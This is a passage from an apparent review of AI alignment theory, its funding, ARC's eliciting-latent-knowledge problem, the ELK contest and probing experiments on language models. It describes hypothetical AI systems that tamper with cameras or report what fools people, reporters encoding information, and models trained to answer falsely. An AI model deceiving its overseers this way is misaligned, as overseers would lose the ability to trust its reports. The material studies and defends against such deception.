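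Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consists of her and Appel. In her funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she listed the main current problems as how learners exploit a world made of reusable parts, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents can learn about each other. She hopes work on the first might explain why deep learning generalises so well, or lead to rival algorithms with better guarantees. Experimenters could test an explanation of deep learning.

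### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners, studying the same world, will arrive at roughly the same summaries of it. It implies that an AI, like a person, would find something like the concept "tree" more useful than tracking every molecule in one. If the AI also learned something close to the human concept of human values, aligning it would be much easier. Wentworth argued in "Alignment by Default" that there was a real chance of this happening without much special effort.

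One of his first general results, the Telephone Theorem (2021), describes what happens to information that passes through a long series of steps. Each step can lose information about the start but can't restore it. In the limit, whatever survives must be something that each step passes on perfectly. If people in a line each shuffle a hand of cards a little and pass it on, the original order is eventually lost, but the cards are the same. Wentworth's idea is that useful concepts are like the cards, since they capture the information about a system that still reaches someone observing it from far away.

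From 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell worked on a more precise notion, the natural latent. One example involves a coin with an unknown bias and two separate batches of flips. The bias is a natural latent if, once you know it, one batch gives no further information about the other, and if you can work out the bias from either batch alone. The second condition roughly holds with 1,000 flips per batch, because a batch usually fixes the bias to within about 3 percentage points. It clearly fails with 10 flips, when the margin is about 30 points.

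The main theorem has a short proof in the exact case. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the flips, but one explains them with a summary A and the other with a summary B, both natural latents. Given A, the two batches are independent. But each batch alone determines B, which is possible for independent batches only if B has a single possible value given A. So A determines B. Swapping A and B in the argument shows that B also determines A, so the two summaries contain the same information.

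This explains how two minds could mean the same thing by a word, but it doesn't show that training produces minds that use natural latents. In *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan made a similar complaint about the earlier theorems. They found that several held only in infinite limits, that some proofs needed repair, and that little evidence connected the mathematics to what trained networks learn.

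Wentworth and Lorell's later theorems allow for approximation, which answers part of the first criticism. But in 2024 they published a counterexample showing that two agents with almost identical predictions can have completely different natural latents. This is a serious gap, because no two trained networks make exactly the same predictions. It might matter little if such cases are rare in practice, which again only experiments could show.

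The best-known experiments came from other researchers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by checking whether they treated the same images as similar. Models that performed well on a range of tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the paper left open whether this was strong agreement. The results lean in Wentworth's favour, but large models learn from similar data using similar methods, so some agreement would be unsurprising even if the world had no natural abstractions.

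### Who paid

Both researchers received early support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which collected donations and made many grants to individuals and small projects. The fund gave Kosoy $100,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, was more excited about it than any other in that round, though he wrote that he had been unable to fully understand her agenda. He relied mainly on strongly positive references from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and some independent researchers. He also knew some of her other research and her critiques of other people's work.

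He recommended a second $100,000 in the period covered by the report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). He still hadn't found anyone who could explain the work to him in a fairly straightforward way, and he guessed that it would mainly expose mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence. The money covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years while MIRI paid the other half, which implies a full stipend of about $100,000 a year.

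Wentworth's grant was smaller and more specific. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report lists $35,000 for tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, found the project exciting but would have supported Wentworth whether or not he did. He thought researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so they could follow ideas others didn't find promising.

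Hubinger pointed out that he, Garrabrant and Demski all thought highly of Wentworth's research, and he considered MIRI's researchers good judges of agent foundations. They were probably the best informed judges available. But MIRI staff also vouched for Kosoy, and MIRI was paying half her stipend by the time of her second grant. Because these references came from people who shared an outlook, they are weaker evidence than the same number from people with different outlooks.

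By 2025 the largest awards to these researchers were coming through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Evaluators estimate how valuable each extra dollar to an applicant would be, and software combines their estimates according to how much Tallinn wants to defer to each evaluator.

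| Period | Recipient | Amount | Funder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Kosoy | $100,000 | Long-Term Future Fund | Learning-theoretic agenda |
| April 2021 | Wentworth | $35,000 | Long-Term Future Fund | Tools to test natural abstractions |
| 2022 to early 2023 | Kosoy | $100,000 | Long-Term Future Fund | Half a stipend for two years |
| 2025 | CORAL | $140,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support |
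| 2025 | Wentworth | $258,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support of his research |
| 2025 | Lorell | $230,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support of his research |

They also received other money. Kosoy reported that CORAL had spent about $400,000 in a year. Besides the two funds and MIRI, its funders included a donor lottery, in which donors pool their gifts and a randomly chosen winner decides where the money goes, and ARIA, a British government agency for speculative research. She was trying to raise enough to hire a third researcher for about a year, but the application raised nothing.

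The two funds' published explanations set no milestones or stopping conditions for any of these grants. Wentworth set his own time limit, writing in a September 2021 update that he had given the project six months before stopping to re-evaluate it. When asked in her application how the project might fail, Kosoy answered that the chosen research direction might turn out largely unsuccessful, but she didn't say how anyone would recognise this.

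#### MIRI's former theorists

When MIRI closed its agent foundations team, a reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others would support themselves. Demski had a Patreon account but didn't expect it to become his main income.

Sam Eisenstat, another of MIRI's theorists, did much better. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $593,000 for his research programme in 2025, more than it recommended for Wentworth and Lorell combined. Half was to go through MIRI, so the institute would still handle some of the money for this kind of research a year after closing the team. James Payor, also formerly of MIRI, was to get $202,000. Soares and Bourgon sat on the six-person panel that accounted for $251,000 of Eisenstat's total, but the published figures don't show what either of them thought of his work.

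Funding for agent foundations continued after MIRI gave up on it. But Tallinn funded all the 2025 awards described here, so a change in his priorities could affect nearly everyone at once.

### A chain of short grants

Short grants let a funder start cheaply and learn about the researcher. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Alexander Turner about $30,000 in each of three years, mostly for formal work on AI systems that seek power or cause side effects. In 2023 it approved $220,000 for a further year. Habryka had never been very excited by the directions Turner chose, but he thought the work itself was good. He also thought some of it had proved him partly wrong, which he considered especially worth rewarding. Turner had meanwhile moved towards experiments on steering language models by changing their internal activity. A long grant tied to his original project might have discouraged this move,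 though a long grant for general research would not have.

The drawback of annual grants is that they can end for reasons unrelated to the research. If a theorist has an 80% chance of winning each annual renewal, the chance of reaching a fifth year is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At $100,000 a year, the funder spends $336,000 on average, compared with $500,000 for a five-year grant. The saving is worthwhile only if the projects the funder drops are mostly the weaker ones.

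The fund's history suggests that this would often not have happened. Money for such work fell in late 2022, around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the managers raised their standard for grants. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. In July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it still wanted to make.

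Applying for grants also takes time from research, as Demski found, and repeated grants don't solve isolation. In 2021 a Long-Term Future Fund manager, considering a third grant to an independent forecasting researcher, warned that people who work alone for years can lose touch with what a field needs. The manager recommended sharing unfinished work more widely, which takes little effort and would also give funders more to look at.

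Hubinger's "sort of tenure" was meant to give researchers some of the security of a long grant. Unlike university tenure, which binds the university, it depended on a few managers keeping both their views and their jobs. In August 2026 they stepped down and closed the fund. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had other work they considered more valuable and that many more funders now supported AI safety. It adds that unusual grants, including some to individuals, had taken a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risks for the parent charity.

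The managers didn't pass on the fund's name, because they thought its record mostly reflected their own judgment. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* advertises grants that are early-stage, fast and "tolerant of failure", typically of $10,000 to $150,000. Such grants may be very good for someone with a new idea, but they aren't patient funding, and they are less obviously suited to Kosoy, whose programme is years old and needs salaries more than a quick start.

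Theorists can also apply to other funders. Habryka started Lightcone Commons, which plans a funding round about every three months. It expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with money from donors including Tallinn and Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to recommend $20 million to $40 million across all causes in autumn 2026. More funders would make one refusal less likely to end a programme, but each funder still has to judge whether the mathematics is good.

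### Judging theory without experiments

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, tried to explain the difficulty in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). He wants to understand agents in the real world, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. He reads maths books and tries to prove theorems. When people ask what experiments he plans to run, he struggles to think how one would be relevant.

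Altair's reason is that the powerful agents he studies don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be far too dangerous. He doesn't think current models show the behaviour he wants to understand. He also thinks researchers have enough facts. They already know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but not what follows from them. He compares this with Alan Turing's 1936 work on computation, which was meant to help people understand real machines. Altair is confident that Turing's work didn't depend on experiments. People also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

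A commenter from outside AI safety replied to the essay that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that people remember the exceptions. Computation, the commenter argued, may be an unusually easy idea to formalise. There are also agents to study already, including humans and AI models that anyone can question cheaply. The commenter saw no reason to trust a theory of agents that explains nothing about either when it is applied to the first dangerous AI. The commenter also thought that Altair was missing an important fact, which is how far real systems behave like agents.

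Another reader defended the approach by pointing to Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines. Most experiments lead nowhere too, and a method that rarely works can be worth using if its successes are large enough. The commenter answered that scientists came to trust such ideas by checking them against experiments, and that someone who can't imagine a relevant experiment can't find out that a theory is wrong for the problem.

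Altair is right that people can make progress on concepts without experiments, and logical induction is a fair example. But the commenter has the better argument about funding, because donors choose among many elegant theories, and a correct proof can't show which one describes the AI systems they are worried about. The commenter's point about existing models also gets stronger as those models act more like agents.

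The comparison with Turing suggests a test that falls between proof and experiment. Turing's definition of computation persuaded people partly because Alonzo Church and others had defined it quite differently and arrived at the same class of computable functions. If several groups of agent foundations researchers independently reached equivalent definitions of, say, a correctable agent, a funder would have some reason to think they had found a real concept. This hasn't happened yet. Specialists in learning theory can already judge Kosoy's bounds without experiments, by checking whether they improve on earlier ones, but that doesn't show whether the bounds are relevant to alignment.

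Altair's description fits Wentworth's programme less well. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a prediction about networks that already exist, so experiments could count against it. In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund paid for tools to run such tests. A clear result from them, for or against the hypothesis, would help the next funder more than another set of references.

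## Eliciting latent knowledge: the problem ARC posed in 2021

ARC's theorists couldn't test most of their ideas by experiment either. Instead, their rule was to reject any idea that could plausibly fail. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied this rule to one problem and found a weakness in every solution they had thought of.

ARC chose a narrower problem than MIRI had. It set aside the questions of what agency is, what makes an AI correctable and which decision theory is right, because its researchers thought it was hard even to know what such theories should accomplish before they were needed to solve a concrete problem.

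### A diamond in a vault

ARC's example is an AI that protects a diamond. The diamond sits in a building full of sensors and machinery, which the owners don't know how to operate well enough to stop a clever thief. They can watch the room through a camera, so they train a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it expects to follow. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

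A search like this can find plans that no person could understand. One plan might stop a burglar, while another might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture of the room, and the predicted videos would look equally good. Extra cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on the owners installing sensors faster than their AI could find ways around them.

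ARC wanted to ask the predictor instead. If it correctly predicts that a camera someone has tampered with will keep showing a diamond, it must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The owners would need only a truthful answer to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", even if they didn't understand the trick.

### Two reporters with the same score

To get an answer, the owners add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice. The reporter scores well when it agrees with those people. The owners hope it will keep answering truthfully when a much stronger AI runs the vault.

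To look for a failure, Christiano and colleagues imagined a tidy predictor that works as a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, used to calculate the probability of some variables from the values of others. They imagined that people also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

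Two quite different reporters would get perfect scores in training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It goes through the points in space until it finds the diamond, and reports which of the person's categories that place belongs to.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

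People judge the easy cases correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers there. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. The translator never scores higher than the simulator in training, and if the people labelling the examples ever make a mistake, the simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. An owner who ended up with the simulator would still have a system that does best by fooling people.

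### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. A round has these steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people reason.
3. The builder explains what a good reporter would do in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
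5. The builder can argue that the situation is impossible, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the argument works, the breaker has to find another case. If it doesn't, the builder needs another strategy.

The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely, but the failure has to be clear. The question must be about something concrete, the answer must be plainly wrong, and the predictor must plainly "know" better. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge, and thought they could manage without one as long as every strategy failed in clear-cut cases. The builder's strategy can use only a little more computation than training the same AI without it, because developers might otherwise choose the unsafe version that needs less computation.

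The breaker's counterexample sometimes turns out to be impossible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) recalled imagining an AI that predicted everything by simulating the world atom by atom. This was impossible because the computer running the simulation was part of the world and would have had to simulate itself. But he could fix the counterexample by giving the AI a coarser model that was still unfamiliar to people, which led to the same failure.

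The builder's early attempts at the vault problem relied on better training data. In one, a human operator could deliberately try to fool other people and then label what had really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer happens to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer gets some training examples wrong, as the builder wanted. But training could also produce a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter would label every training example correctly and still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows.

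The builder could use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that a network might learn something through training with far fewer resources than assistants would need to discover and explain it, so people still couldn't learn some of what the predictor knows with the resources available. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data wouldn't be enough and that the builder would also have to look at how a reporter arrives at its answers.

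### Penalising the wrong reporter

One way to favour the direct translator is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of everything a person believes about the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. If both answer the training questions equally well, the penalty should favour the direct translator.

The breaker replies that the simulator's size depends on how complicated people's model of the world is, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the simulator takes 10 million numbers to specify and the translator takes one for every 100 in the predictor. The translator is smaller than the simulator if the predictor has 100 million numbers, since it needs only 1 million, but larger if the predictor has 10 billion, since it then needs 100 million. Something similar could happen with a reporter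 that has to count the people in a room. The conversion into "three people" gets longer as the predictor's description of the room moves from solid objects to molecules, atoms or physical fields.

The builder could instead penalise computation time. This could favour the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to go through a person's reasoning from the beginning. The breaker can object that looking things up is also slow if an answer depends on trillions of variables. But inference problems can be arbitrarily hard, so the simulator's job can get harder too. The breaker therefore has to add that the training questions might not be hard enough to slow the simulator down, and that the hardest ones, such as reading an encrypted message, might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less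 discouraging than the earlier ones, since there might still be a set of questions that gives the translator a lasting advantage.

The builder's third penalty increases with how much of the predictor's work must be done before a reporter can answer. The simulator needs the video, which the predictor produces last, while the translator can take its answer from earlier steps.

This time the breaker imagines a careful thief, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, that is enough to establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief takes it. A reporter can use less computation by stopping at this point and answering "safe", so the penalty rewards the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

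Christiano and colleagues considered two more penalties, one for reporters that would work equally well with many different predictors and one for answers that were inconsistent across similar situations. They had a counterexample to each, but admitted that their argument against the consistency check was far from conclusive. By then they were no longer sure that the problem contained any fundamental difficulty. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution existed, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem.

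### The prize contest

ARC then opened the problem to outsiders through a prize contest. Holden Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu at the time, and that the contest was mostly a way to find people they might hire. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set out the terms. Entrants had until 15 February 2022 to submit a training strategy. A proposal would earn $5,000 if it dealt with all the counterexamples published so far, so that the breaker would have to invent a new one. ARC would pay $50,000 for an idea it hadn't considered, if the idea looked promising enough or if breaking it took a new idea.

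To make the target clear, ARC listed nine features that a difficult case could have. For example, the predictor's model might be far larger than people's, or tampering might leave no trace anyone could ever find. A proposal had to work in a case with all nine, unless the entrant could show that some were impossible or contradicted each other. ARC also gave four people a total of $11,000 for earlier proposals and added the counterexamples to those proposals to the list.

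The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reported 197 proposals. None won the $50,000 prize, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The awards totalled $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal.

One prizewinning idea was to require the reporter's answers to change gradually. For example, a thief might put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each one after that, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The theft is almost the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator's answer hardly changes. The human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", because people can no longer see the screen go up. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" barely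 changes a sentence but can greatly change what it says about the world, so with this predictor even truthful answers would change abruptly.

ARC had a counterexample to each of the other main families too:

| Proposal | Why it might work | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state | True answers carry useful information about that state | The reporter can pass on the information in code, through its answers to questions people can't check |
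| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | The simulator needs the video, while the translator can use earlier results | It may take less information to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The reporter would know too little to work out what people will think | The most efficient compression may itself rely on simulating people |
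| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter would need only a small change at each step | The predictor may start using a completely new way of predicting, for which simulating people is simpler than translating |

When ARC announced the contest, it said it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible strategies. It was pleased with the quality of the entries, and some contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before. But most of them explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

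If most of the 197 attempts matched ideas that two people already had, there may be fewer natural approaches left than ARC first thought. This is limited evidence, though, because the entrants weren't independent. They had all been pointed to the same report, and ARC had told them that it doubted better data would be enough and was most interested in proposals for looking inside the model.

The contest showed that newcomers could quickly learn to do this kind of work. Karnofsky, who had never written machine learning code, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* noted that his proposals would have won $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

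### What a refutation can tell a funder

Christiano and colleagues knew that many machine learning researchers distrust alignment theory because it lacks good feedback, and they shared many of these concerns. They used the game to get better feedback, since a proposal can fail within an afternoon and an outsider can follow the reason. This is an advantage over Soares's reports of feeling less confused.

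Refutations are much less informative about how close anyone is to a solution. Christiano and colleagues focused on the part of the problem that arises because people and the predictor use different variables, and they couldn't say whether it was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

A long run of failures doesn't settle the matter either, especially if many of the proposals overlap. Christiano gave a 50% chance that the problem has a solution. Suppose, for illustration, that if it does, each new idea has a 1 in 200 chance of being the right one. If 197 independent ideas fail, the chance that a solution exists drops to 27%. If those 197 proposals contain only ten different ideas, it drops to just 49%.

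Even success would be hard to recognise. At best, Christiano expected convincing arguments, rather than a proof, that a method was safe, backed by some years of trying and failing to find a plausible way for it to go wrong.

The method also depends on somebody's judgement of what is plausible. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decided that a failure story was good enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't. Yet he had been more lenient with iterated amplification, an earlier proposal in which AI assistants help people supervise a stronger AI. He had a story about how it could fail by the time he finished writing up an early version, but until mid-2017 he still thought that something like it might work without too many big changes. That may have been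 reasonable, since many flaws can be fixed. But it means researchers also have to judge which failures are fatal, which is harder for an outsider to check.

One kind of negative result could have given a funder reason to stop. Christiano thought a second way to succeed would be to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, ideally with a simple case that defeats every approach. When it published the 2021 report, ARC thought nobody had yet found a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty.

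The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to make progress by the end of 2022, and progress in either direction would have met that hope. It has said that it expects to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about solving them or grows enough to branch out. This statement is looser than a stopping condition because it includes neither a date nor a result that would make ARC more pessimistic.

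### Should a method have to work in the worst case?

Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, worked on a very similar problem but didn't accept ARC's standard. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) argued that trained networks have a surprising amount of helpful structure, and that using it may even be necessary. Networks often represent a feature of a text, such as whether its tone is positive, in a simple way that a researcher can find. Truth also has structure, since a statement and its denial can't both be true. A breaker can always reject a method that relies on such regularities by imagining a network without them, even if the method would work on nearly every real network.

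ARC concedes that its approach can have this drawback. Christiano and colleagues defended it mainly because they feared that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. They also thought the higher standard might make research easier, because it lets people work with simple cases. If they never found a solution, they would still have a list of specific failures for experimenters to watch for.

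Some people complained that the imagined networks were unrealistically tidy. Christiano replied that he had never seen an alignment method that worked *because* a network was messy, so a method that fails on a tidy network will probably fail on a real one. This answers the complaint well, but it doesn't really answer Burns, who relies on regularities that real networks have and an imagined one may lack.

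*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) separates several reasons for assuming the worst. If an opponent is searching for a weakness, it is sensible to assume that they will find any that exists. Training isn't such an opponent, because it doesn't aim to produce a dishonest model. It therefore matters how common dishonest models are among those training might produce, not whether one could exist.

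Cryptographers make pessimistic assumptions for another reason. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false, because a code that stays secure under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. ARC's reasoning is closest to this, and it makes sense only if the problem can still be solved under the pessimistic assumptions. Christiano put the chance of that at no better than even.

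Both kinds of reasoning apply to the vault. Once the system searches for plans that the reporter approves, it is in effect an opponent, and even rare wrong answers are dangerous because the search may find them. But Burns has the stronger case on how often training produces a human simulator in the first place.

Christiano wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on at the same time, because he thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. A physicist who visited ARC recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the problem had made sense philosophically, but that it was hard to see what experiments one could run on existing models. The 2021 report left open which of the two reporters training would find, and the builder and the breaker can't settle that on paper.

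## Experiments that grew out of the ELK problem

Within a year of ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), other groups were running related experiments on existing language models. Their work is the clearest available test of spillover, meaning useful results that others draw from a programme beyond its stated goal. It counts as spillover only if those groups wouldn't have done much the same work without ARC.

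### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns, the Berkeley student who rejected ARC's worst-case standard, looked for helpful structure in real networks. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

For each yes-no question, CCS gives a language model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. A probe, which is a small classifier that sees only these activations, assigns each text a probability of being true. Nobody shows the probe any correct answers. Training instead minimises the average, over all the questions, of

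(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and correcting for its bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. CCS doesn't identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one, so they reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

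"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also reports a test in which wrongly answered questions were placed before the real one. They cut the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The extra text may have confused the model, since correctly answered questions affected it in much the same way, so the result does not establish that the model kept its knowledge while giving false answers. The researchers knew of no suitable way to test CCS on a model that was actively lying.

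Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google (2023) then showed, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that the CCS loss has no special connection to truth. They proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any feature that divides the questions in two. For example, if someone adds "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of every question, a probe can reach zero loss by giving "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the word is "banana", and doing the opposite when it is "shed".

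The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes detected the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. CCS and two similar methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion. When the prompt only described her views in general terms, almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her answers on the texts those views were about.

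Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. This problem, which had now appeared in a real network, resembles ARC's worry about a reporter that simulates people. ARC's tentative counterexample to a consistency penalty had also given researchers a reason to doubt CCS before anyone tried it, but the Google proof is only a few lines long and does not rely on ARC's report.

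### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the test that CCS had lacked. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, when checking addition, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

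They trained probes on Alice's answers alone and tested them on Bob's. To imitate overseers who can check only simple cases, they also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

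On the hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the difference between those two scores. Without the jump in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%. So these models still represented the right answer when they gave the wrong one, and a simple probe could usually find it.

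CCS did worse, recovering 54%. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's and the hard ones, it recovered only 15%. That removes much of its appeal, since the main reason to use a method without labels is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer.

They also tested a detector that flags unusual activations instead of trying to extract the truth. It learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions, then distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

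The experiment covers an important part of ELK, but the ambiguity in its training data differs from the one ARC worried about. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also what the model is about to output, so a probe trained on these questions might learn either. Probes on the later layers sometimes followed the output. ARC worried that a reporter might learn what people would believe, but Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that have little to do with what would fool a person.

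### Training a model on its own labels

The most practical result came from the AI company Anthropic. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which Burns co-authored, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a method intended for training models on tasks that people judge badly. In ICM, a model labels its own training examples.

ICM searches for a set of labels that make sense together. Its score adds up how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others, then subtracts a penalty for each contradiction, such as two different answers to a sum both being marked correct. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the program picks an example, assigns the label to which the model gives the highest probability given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally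 one that lowers it, so it doesn't get stuck early on.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, on these labels. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of the best CCS probe.

| Task | ICM labels | Human or reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference) | 63.0% |
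| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers) | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (reference) | Not tested |

The last task matters most for ELK because people scored only 60% on it. A method that only imitated human judges should have scored about the same. ICM reached 80%, so it was using something the model had learned that the judges didn't know.

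ICM also worked at commercial scale, which makes it a usable method in the terms used for MIRI's research. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies with Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on those labels, and used that model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding.

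However, ICM finds only the concept that the model most readily applies to the data. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model didn't associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why ICM often works. Labels to which a pretrained model assigns high joint probability are, in effect, the simplest account of the data, and simple accounts tend to generalise.

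### Three ways it can fail

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when truth isn't the most prominent concept. They used Llama 3.1 models to compare CCS, other probes and several prompting methods. One of the prompting methods was a relative of ICM that needs less compute and that another study had found about as accurate, but they did not test ICM itself. The research came out of the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes.

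The first experiments added distractions to maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of the two solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Another experiment used statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked which statements were true, nearly every method sorted them mainly by political leaning.

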